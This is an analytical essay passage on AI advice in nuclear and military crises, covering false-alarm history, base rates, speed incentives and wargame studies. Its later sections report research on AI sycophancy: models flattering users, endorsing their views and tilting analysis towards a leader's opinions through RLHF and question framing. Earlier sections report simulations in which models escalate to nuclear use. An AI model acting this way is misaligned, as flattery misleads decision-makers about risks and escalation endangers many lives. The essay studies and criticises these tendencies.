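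| | What the screens showed | What people could check | Time | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, NORAD and other command posts | A large Soviet missile attack | Satellites and radars directly, which showed no launches | About six minutes to rule out an attack | Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system |
| 3 June 1980, US command posts | Missile launches in changing numbers that made little sense | NORAD's own sensors, which showed no launches | Minutes | A faulty computer chip |
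| 26 September 1983, Petrov | One American missile launch, then four more | Satellite images, which settled nothing; ground radars could not yet see a missile | About five minutes to report, then several more waiting for radar | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds |

In 1979 several command posts saw the same false attack, but they were all receiving it from one source, so their agreement was no further evidence that it was real. The same is true of advisers who merely repeat each other in Goldman's account of expert testimony. Officers ruled out an attack by checking sensors that didn't depend on the faulty data. By then fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, without President Carter on board the command aircraft.

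Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoir that one of the false alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone at about three in the morning that the Soviets had launched 220 missiles. He asked for confirmation, and in a second call he was told the number was 2,200. About a minute before he planned to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates links this to the 1979 test data, but that alarm happened later in the morning, so the calls may date from June 1980. Either way, Brzezinski could not check the warning himself, and the confirmation he received was false. If the third call had come a few minutes later, Carter would have had to consider a warning that his closest adviser on the subject believed.

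Petrov had less evidence than the Americans, since he had no independent sensor that could confirm or rule out an attack in time. He knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had been only about 50% sure. Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and historians disagree about what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

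These cases show that people can reject a computer's warning under extreme pressure, but not that they can tell false warnings from real ones, because every warning was false. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have done just as well. The officers' success may also reflect the equipment of the time, which let them compare a computer's display with the separate sensors. The Pentagon plans to have AI combine satellite, radar and other intelligence. This could make warnings more accurate, but if officers see only the combined result, they will lose the check that worked in 1979 and 1980.

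### What an alarm means

A leader can judge a warning without understanding the satellites behind it, but needs to know how common real attacks are. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. Suppose also that one occasion in 1,000 is a real attack. In 100,000 occasions there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would catch 99. There would also be 99,900 occasions without an attack, and the system would raise a false alarm on 999 of them. So of the 1,098 alarms, only 99 would be real:

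P(attack | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Someone who hears that the system is "99% accurate" could easily think an attack is 99% likely. A leader who knows the real figure is 9% might still move to a safe place or put bomber crews on alert, since 9% is a very high chance of nuclear attack. But the leader would have a strong reason to wait before ordering anything irreversible.

If a second, independent system with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would rise from 9% to about 91%. If it did not, the chance would fall back to one in 1,000. The American officers got roughly this kind of independent check by checking their sensors.

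The same calculation applies to Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with five missiles, whereas half of false alarms would look like that. A 9% chance of attack then falls to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, but they show how someone who cannot inspect the sensors could still have good reason to doubt them.

The hard part is choosing the base rate, the share of occasions on which there is a real attack. The result depends heavily on it:

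| Base rate of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |

The historical record can't provide a base rate for real attacks. A US Senate report in 1980 counted 147 warnings over 18 months that officers had to assess as possible attacks, and none was real. It also isn't obvious whether the rate should be per hour of watching, per bright spot on a satellite image, or per some other unit. In a crisis, the leader's staff would have to raise the base rate to reflect the rival's behaviour, using intelligence assessments that AI may also have helped to write. In the Soviet Union in 1983, such an estimate could have drawn on the VRYAN model and the alarming reports that KGB officers sent without believing them. If the assessments overstated the rival's intention to attack, a false alarm from the satellites would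 look much more credible.

AI could also make the alarms more reliable. Agahi suggests it could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and spot unusual readings from a faulty sensor. If this cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9% to about 50% at the original base rate. Leaders would have better reason to believe such a system, but they would see it make mistakes less often.

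Someone has to do this calculation before the deadline, preferably before the crisis. A leader with six minutes is unlikely to consider a base rate unless the briefing includes one. Having it lets the leader reject a weak warning because it is weak, instead of relying only on general trust or distrust of the system.

### Whether leaders would defer as experimental subjects do

People sometimes defer to AI in experiments, but leaders in crises might defer less because they have staff, confidence and stakes that experimental subjects lack. These differences don't necessarily help a leader tell good advice from bad.

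In 1979 and 1980, officers identified the false alarms before the president had to act. But officers and other staff face the deadline too, before the president does. If an analyst defers to a system and an adviser defers to the analyst, the president can question both carefully without learning that neither checked the system's output. Experiments on analysts and duty officers may therefore reveal more about a president's real authority than experiments on presidents would. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification as their task partly because it would fall to fairly junior personnel rather than White House officials.

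Confidence seems to make people harder to sway. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced and self-confident experts relied less on the AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice question wrong. In both studies, though, the confidence was about the task. Heads of government are often confident because they have won elections and survived earlier crises, which doesn't show that they can interpret a missile warning. Such confidence could lead them to reject good advice as readily as bad.

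High stakes might make leaders more careful without improving their use of AI advice. Participants in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* spent 40% longer on their first decision when they could lose money, and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but they were less accurate and used the advice less appropriately. In the Israeli study, high stakes increased aversion to AI, but participants could always avoid killing civilians by refusing the strike the AI recommended. A president who receives a missile warning may have no comparably safe choice, because waiting could mean losing the forces needed to retaliate. The study therefore doesn't show how a leader would respond to an AI that reports an attack on the leader's own country.

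The experiments also used AI advisers that were wrong far more often than any system a government would knowingly give a president. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, and about half of the answers from Shaw and Nave's assistant were wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiments may therefore understate how readily a leader would accept a mistake from a system that had been right the last 500 times.

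## Rival states and shorter decision times

The officers who handled the false alarms had only minutes because missiles fly fast. Many strategists expect AI to shorten the time for other decisions too, since each government will fear that a rival with faster analysis will act first. The argument has four steps:

1. AI lets a rival act sooner.
2. Whoever acts second loses something they can't get back, such as missiles, ships or territory.
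3. Each side must therefore decide faster.
4. Faster decisions leave no time for judgement.

If this is right, leaders could lose real authority without any automation bias. A president might doubt an AI assessment and approve it anyway, because checking it would take longer than the rival is likely to wait.

The idea that combat could become too fast for people to control is older than today's language models. CNAS (2021) described how Chinese scholars called this a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans called it "hyperwar". Both terms refer to forces that are already fighting. Whether heads of government face the same time pressure depends mostly on whether the slower side would suffer a loss it can't recover from.

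### When acting first pays

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each choose between being fast, which means approving an AI-supported recommendation at once, and being slow, which means taking time to check it. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. In this table, the side that acts first gains a lasting advantage:

| | B is fast | B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A is fast | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
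| A is slow | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B is slow, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being slow. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being slow. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by being slow. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders in this position would hurry even if they were calm, well informed and suspicious of computers.

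Now suppose that each side's forces can survive a first blow:

| | B is fast | B is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A is fast | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| A is slow | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

A now does better by one point if it is slow, whatever B does. A government with missile submarines that an enemy can't find could retaliate just as effectively tomorrow as today, so it loses little by waiting, whereas acting on a false warning could start a war. The two tables differ in how much the slower side loses, though the AI may be equally fast in both.

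A leader may not know which table applies. With these numbers, hurrying gains the leader one point in the first table and loses one in the second, so the leader should hurry only if the first table is more than 50% likely to apply. That judgement depends on how vulnerable the country's own forces are, and the estimate of that may also come from AI analysis. If the estimate exaggerates the danger, the leader will hurry needlessly, even if the analysis is right about everything the rival is doing.

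The first table also assumes that two hasty governments end up only moderately badly off. If haste on both sides meant nuclear war, their score of 2 would be far too high. If that score were 0, a leader who expected the rival to hurry would do better by waiting, which scores 1. Each side would still prefer to be the only one to hurry, but hurrying would no longer be the better choice whatever the other did.

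### How much time different crises allow

Even a leader who has to decide sooner doesn't necessarily have less time to think:

time for judgement = time before the leader must decide − time needed to produce the assessment.

A rival's AI can reduce the first quantity, and the government's own AI can reduce the second.

A rival's AI makes little difference to the deadline in missile warning, because a long-range missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent however good the attacker's software is. Faster analysis by the defender could therefore give the president more minutes to think. The greater danger is that AI might help a rival find submarines or mobile launchers before a war. Leaders who feared this could reasonably think that the first table described their situation and that they had to fire their missiles before losing them.

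Cyber operations can leave equally little time. Experts in a US-China dialogue warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Washington or Beijing could then have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. But most of the actions a government must take within minutes are defensive, such as disconnecting a network, and technicians can take them without asking the president. Retaliation can usually wait until investigators know who was responsible. Waiting is harder after an attack on nuclear command, because leaders may fear that they will soon be unable to give orders.

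A crisis over Taiwan or a land border would normally unfold over days or weeks, since fleets and armies take time to assemble, but it can still move quickly. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 that lasted only days but escalated to Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. The slower side may also lose territory that is very hard to retake, so the first table could well apply.

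Suppose a rival could invade an island three days after its preparations first become visible, and the defending government needs two days to agree on an assessment. The leader then has one day to think. If AI cuts the rival's preparation time to two and a half days and the defender's assessment time to one, the leader has a day and a half to think, even though the decision is due half a day sooner.

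Leaders can also do some of their thinking in advance. A president can't decide what a ship's captain should do when an unknown boat approaches at speed, but can approve the rules the captain follows. The captain's decision then still reflects the president's judgement, provided the rules cover something like the situation that arises.

### American and Chinese writing on speed

American writing presents speed mainly as a way to understand a situation before the enemy does. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a Pentagon project to connect sensors, commanders and weapons through a network that uses AI to help process the data. The expectation is that a state that processes more information will see dangers and opportunities sooner.

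American writers are more cautious about nuclear weapons. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but he thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. However, Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, as saying in August that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing nuclear escalation. Having more of these options gives a president more choices to make during a war, and so more occasions to rely on quick analysis.

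Chinese military writing is more explicit about what commanders give up for speed. In *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a November article in the military newspaper PLA Daily, Zhang and Meng (2026) argue that commanders should stop looking for the best possible plan. They expect conditions to change too fast for that, so software should list the possible plans with their current odds and costs, and the commander should pick the most adaptable one. They describe this as a move from finding the best answer in ample time to coping in limited time. They leave strategic judgement and the weighing of values to people. But they also expect military understanding to expand from what people can follow to what machines can calculate, which would leave commanders basing their judgement on odds that nobody could check.

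Other Chinese writers differ on how far to rely on AI in command. Sizov (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, reports on an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Chinese army's engineering university. Zhu wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. By contrast, PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) warns that command remains uncertain despite faster computing and wider sensing, which have embedded the uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain.

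These articles are about battlefield command and don't show how Xi Jinping would decide whether to start a war. Still, his choices would depend on assessments from officers who had learned to value a satisfactory answer now over a better one later. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Having a person approve a plan within 30 seconds would satisfy that agreement.

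### AI models in simulated crises

A leader with no time to question AI advice depends on what the system tends to recommend. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied this by having language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models didn't see, such as 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

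At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a step at the nuclear level, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. The median of its highest scores was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude's median was around 850 in both kinds of game, but its record fell from six wins in six games without a deadline to two in six with one.

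The models knew from the deadlines when a defeat would become final, but they weren't rushed, because they went through the same steps of reasoning in every turn. The results therefore have more to do with the prospect of an irrecoverable loss than with hurry. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effects of the two. The deadline games included a feared first strike and a threat to a regime's survival, whereas GPT-5.2's open-ended games were mostly about alliances and shifts in power. A player with more at stake might escalate with or without a deadline. Payne thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, but a dozen games are too few to settle the question.

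If Payne is right, the wording of a request could affect the advice. Staff who told a system that the president had one last chance to act might receive more violent options than staff who described the same facts without the deadline. The deadline would also give them less time to notice that their wording had affected the options.

The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's action with a more violent one without telling the opponent it was a mistake. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe but more limited action. Real leaders might also misread an accident, and more time would help them only if they used it to ask the other side what had happened.

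Payne's study had no human players for comparison, but an earlier study did. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise an American president about a confrontation near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and boats of China's maritime militia. In the second part of the game, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. Three OpenAI models simulated teams of experts in the same crisis.

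GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon select targets. Describing the simulated advisers as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what they recommended, and Lamparth and colleagues call the harmony in the advisers' discussions "farcical". A leader would have learned very little from these discussions, whereas Obama learned something from the disagreements among his advisers before the bin Laden raid.

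The three models are long out of date, so the study is a poor guide to what a current system would recommend. Its method is still useful, because a government could give its experts and its AI system the same simulated crisis and see where they differ before relying on the system in a real one.

### Whether a rival's AI makes people hurry

The competition argument also assumes that leaders will respond to a rival's AI by speeding up. In early 2023, CSIS tested part of this assumption with 29 players who each had more than ten years of national security experience. The players advised a fictional state whose nuclear-armed rival was threatening its ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups, told only one group how advanced the rival's AI was, and asked each player to pick three responses from a list of 24.

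The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Players in both groups combined diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves, and looked for ways to slow the crisis down. Those who didn't know about the rival's AI were, if anything, more eager to talk to the other side.

This is some evidence against the idea that people panic at the thought of a faster rival, but it is weak. With 29 players in two groups, even a difference of 30 percentage points would probably not have reached statistical significance. The players also had no AI adviser of their own, and CSIS compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who didn't, rather than comparing a fast rival with a slow one.

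Players discussed a danger that the payoff tables leave out. They wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but worried that the rival's automated warning system might misidentify this as preparation to attack. One government's attempt to gather information before deciding could then leave the other less time to decide.

### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a game with AI players in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, have a long-standing border dispute. They expected to see the same escalation as earlier researchers. The players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words, and they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and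 the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit aim of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since Payne's players had fixed goals and chose from a menu. They don't know which difference mattered. They describe three competing explanations for the tendency to escalate. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie attribute it to the training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the structure of the game causes it, especially the goals. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

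This explanation would be the most reassuring for leaders, since a government can change an instruction more easily than a model's training. But "resolve the dispute on our terms" is close to what a president might ask for. If the explanation is right, whoever writes the instruction would strongly influence the advice, and under time pressure this could be a junior official who doesn't realise they have that influence. Staff could reduce the risk by asking the AI for options under several aims, such as holding the current border or ending the crisis without further deaths, and showing the president how the recommendations change.

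More runs of the same model would not reveal a bias that affects every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Researchers need something outside the model to compare it with, but nobody has records of leaders making decisions during a nuclear war. Paul Scharre, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), concluded from this lack of data that an AI system would "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis, because AI can't adapt to novelty. That claim is too strong for current systems, which solve many problems that nobody had solved before.

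### Whether AI can give leaders more time

AI might also give leaders more time to decide. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that if AI in early warning and surveillance did this, it could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation. In the equation above, this means producing the assessment sooner while the deadline stays the same.

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler think that AI could also help leaders use the time better. According to Scimex's summary, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they argue that AI can offer an unemotional view and help work out an opponent's various motives, but should complement human judgement because it can't feel the fear or trust that influences the people on both sides. A frightened group might settle on the worst explanation of an opponent's actions without considering others. During the Cuban Missile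 Crisis, an American adviser might have asked a system for several explanations of why the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, and what evidence would distinguish a wish to protect Cuba from preparation for an attack.

The system only has to suggest a possibility that the advisers can investigate. This relies on AI much less than accepting its estimate of a rival's intentions would. The simulated crises don't refute Holmes and Wheeler, because a model that plays a leader aggressively might still describe the other side's fears well when prompted.

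Leaders may not get the time that faster analysis saves. If it saves ten minutes, the government can use them to think or to act ten minutes sooner. It would do better to think in the second payoff table and to act sooner in the first, so the same software could strengthen a leader's judgement in one crisis and leave too little time for it in another. AI may also create more to check. In a Taiwan wargame that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in 2024, players delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. The delay is reassuring about their judgement, but it would put them at a disadvantage against a rival that didn't wait.

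Leaders can gain time most safely by using AI before a crisis. FAS (2025) reports that presenters at a Federation of American Scientists workshop worried less about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output that is meant for a rapid decision and that nobody can check. A leader's staff could spend months using AI to explore how a border crisis might escalate, and discard the implausible results. The leader would then recognise more of the possible explanations when a real crisis came, and would need less help from AI in the final hour.

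### Whether states could verify restraint

If the first payoff table applies, both governments would gain by agreeing to be slow, but each would be tempted to cheat. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the United States and China decided in September to hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Because neither measure includes enforcement or verification, Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work.

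Stokes (2025) had urged both governments to work out how to verify human control over nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) includes the difficulty of international verification among five principles for using AI in this area. Speed is especially difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't observe how long a president thought about an assessment or whether an adviser read the evidence. A government could also install faster software once the inspectors left. It would be very unlikely to let a rival study its crisis software, since the rival might learn how to deceive the system.

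Talking could still help in a situation between those in the two tables. Suppose each side gets 4 if both are slow and 2 if both are fast, but if only one is fast, it gets 3 and the slow one gets 1. Each side then does best by matching the other's speed, so a leader should wait if the rival is more than 50% likely to wait too. Anything that makes the rival's patience more believable is therefore useful, including a channel for explaining that an alarming move was an accident. Such a channel wouldn't be enough in the first table, where a government that knew its rival was slow would gain by being fast.

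Governments can verify some limits on how quickly the other side could attack. Satellites can show whether bombers are on alert at an airfield, and inspectors could check whether warheads are stored away from their missiles. Forces that need hours of preparation can't act immediately on a decision made in seconds. However, a government will accept such limits only if it is confident that its forces would survive an attack that came before they were ready to respond.

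Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements on AI itself. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now could stay relevant for years, and that commercial AI already has partly public standards and testing practices that an agreement could refer to. This is persuasive for warning systems and command networks, which take years to build, but less so for analysis. The analyst whose report nearly sent American forces onto a Chinese ship needed only a chatbot, and an agreement about command networks would not have covered that use.

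## AI analysis that repeats the leader's own views

Even a president with plenty of time to question an AI assessment may see no reason to if it agrees with what the president already thinks. This is confirmation rather than deference, because the president keeps their own judgement and becomes surer of it instead of adopting the system's. The influence also runs from the leader to the system, since the output would change if the leader's opinion did.

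An adviser's agreement is useful to a leader when the adviser would have objected to a bad plan. An AI system may not object if it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter its user.

### How training rewards agreement

Language models can learn to agree with users from the people who rate their answers in training. The ratings train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The reward model scores new answers, and the company adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly. An answer can then score highly just because it agrees with the user. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier research confirmed raters fairly often choose sycophantic answers over correct ones.

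*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process mathematically (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It measures sycophancy as the rate at which a model agrees with a user's false belief when the question reveals that belief. A simplified example shows how a mild preference can build up. Suppose a model agrees with such beliefs 30% of the time. For each question the company draws two answers, and if only one of them agrees with the user, the reward model scores that one higher 60% of the time. The company then trains the model to reproduce the mix of winning answers. If *p* is the share of answers that agree, each round raises it to

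*p* + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

The share rises from 34% after one round to 76% after ten. Real training can amplify a small bias in the same way, though it doesn't proceed in such neat rounds.

*Via Negativa* argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't record whether the rater chose one because it was better or because it was more agreeable. That may be true of comparisons, but companies have other ways to train a model, and some models are much less sycophantic than others.

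### How a question can carry its answer

The wording of a question often reveals the user's view, which the model can then agree with. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured how much more six models agreed with a position when the wording nudged them towards it rather than away from it. A score of zero would mean the wording made no difference. On everyday moral disputes, scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet to 0.52 for a model from Mistral. On a preference task, where the right answer was less clear, they ranged from 0.25 for Claude Opus to 1.35 for Mistral's model. If ambiguity explains the difference, wording should have an especially strong effect on answers about a rival's intentions.

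*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews other studies of how wording affects models' answers. In one, adding "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers. In another, models deferred more to opinions stated in the first person than to those stated in the third, whatever expertise the user claimed. The prompts in *SyPS* (2026) include a request for approval: "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable."

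Officials are unlikely to tell an AI outright what to conclude, but they might ask for a memo on how a blockade would force a rival to withdraw, which assumes that a blockade would work. They could avoid that assumption by asking what the rival would probably do in the month after a blockade.

A model may repeat a user's views even when the user has not stated them. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that models also shift towards the view they associate with the user's political identity. Presidents have published their opinions for years, so a model that knows which president it is working for could infer many of that president's views.

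Feedback could bring an AI system's analysis closer to a leader's views over time. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained copies of the same models on feedback from politically different groups. The copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which American partisans disagree strongly. A government that kept adjusting its system to its officials' ratings might get a similar result without intending to.

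### Whether agreeable AI changes people's minds

In the TIME essay *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026), political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases and present their own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". A leader may look for evidence against a view they know is only their opinion, but is less likely to do so once AI presents it as a finding.

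The best evidence for this warning comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, since one of the human rates in the comparison was zero. That rate was for posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster in 51% of those cases. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time.

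Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Those who read the endorsement rated themselves 62% more "in the right" in one experiment and 43% more in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot, and the agreeable version raised this rating by 25%. It also made them about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

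Two further results fit Yarhi-Milo's argument closely. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the agreeable and critical systems as equally objective, perhaps because the replies were in neutral, academic-sounding language and seldom stated outright that users were right. An adviser's agreement also affected participants more the more objective they thought the adviser was. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. In a crisis, that person is the rival leader, whose point of view a president badly needs to understand.

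Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reported a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings, investing money and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after chatting for about three minutes with an AI assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

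| | No AI | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's considerations that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations | – | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |

The ordinary assistant favoured whatever the user already thought, yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. The gap narrowed at least marginally significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened in only one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the assistant also made people somewhat more accurate.

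The result probably applies to more than the two OpenAI models in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including recent ones like Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6. All were sycophantic on average, but most were less so than the ordinary assistant. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024.

Both studies can be right because they make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorses the user with one that disapproves, and had no neutral version or group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI with no AI. The studies suggest that an agreeable AI is worse than a critical one but often better than none. Its effect on a leader therefore depends on what it replaces. A president may gain from using it instead of thinking alone, but may lose if it takes the place of a call to a sceptical foreign minister.

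The reassuring result also depends on the leader seeing the other 38% of the considerations. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their first leaning when the AI raised more opposing arguments and stated more facts. Their participants read the AI's replies themselves, but a president usually reads a page that staff have condensed. If the staff know what the president wants and cut the objections for length, the page might read more like the replies of the more sycophantic assistant. That assistant was instructed to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning", and an eager aide could easily write similar instructions.

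### What agreement is worth

Conlon and Schwardmann think frequent AI users have learned to expect some flattery and discount it. Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) shows why discounting only partly helps. In their model, the AI has more information about the facts than the user, and its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Some users mistake the tilt for information, and even those who understand and correct for it learn less, because the advice varies less with the facts.

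Suppose a leader thinks a plan is 60% likely to be sound, and compare a frank adviser with an agreeable one.

| | Frank adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of endorsing a sound plan | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of endorsing a bad plan | 20% | 80% |
| Chance the plan is sound, after an endorsement | 86% | 64% |
| Chance the plan is sound, after an objection | 27% | 27% |
| Share of bad plans that draw an objection | 80% | 20% |

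The agreeable adviser's endorsement should barely change the leader's mind. A leader who mistakes this adviser for the frank one will be 86% confident in an endorsed plan when only 64% confidence is justified. Even a leader who knows all these figures will hear no objection from the agreeable adviser to four out of five bad plans. An objection from either adviser is equally strong evidence against a plan, but the agreeable adviser objects far less often.

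Warning leaders about sycophancy may do little good. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) cites research finding that telling users a system is sycophantic lowers their opinion of it but doesn't reliably reduce how much it influences them. Asking a second AI system may not help much either if its input reveals the leader's view, since all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user's opinion.

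### Claude's memo on Iran

AI can also give leaders unwelcome advice. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* describes an exercise by Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University. After the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, de Waal asked Claude to write the memo that a national security adviser might have sent the president beforehand. He asked for the possible outcomes and risks of an attack that started with killing Iran's Supreme Leader, based only on public material from up to 26 February 2026, two days before the war began.

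Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It gave a rapid political collapse in Iran a 10–15% chance, a prolonged regional war 40–50%, and a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners 35–45%. It treated a deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as speculative. Claude predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear, and warned that American and Israeli aims would diverge. It concluded that the operation carried "severe and in several dimensions irreversible strategic costs" in every scenario, and urged the administration to weigh alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage.

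The memo shows that a model can produce a forceful case against a war, but not that it would have done so for a president who wanted one. De Waal's request mentioned risks twice and gave no sign of favouring an attack, so a model that tends to agree with its users might have written the same memo. A better test would repeat the request many times, saying in some versions that the president had nearly decided to attack and in others that the president was reluctant, and check whether the probabilities changed.

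De Waal checked that all the memo's sources dated from 26 February or earlier. That doesn't rule out hindsight, because a model can draw on later events without citing them. The exercise also can't show what difference the memo would have made, because De Waal doesn't know what advice Trump received or whether he took any notice of it.

The caution might also have come from the model's own tendencies rather than from the evidence on Iran. In CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, a test of eight older models, Claude was among those that chose to de-escalate a conflict, while Gemini 1.5 and others chose to escalate. A government that picked the model least inclined to flatter could still get inaccurate analysis, because that model might steer users towards its own opinions, which is the danger *Advising or Convincing?* describes.

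### Courtiers and AI systems

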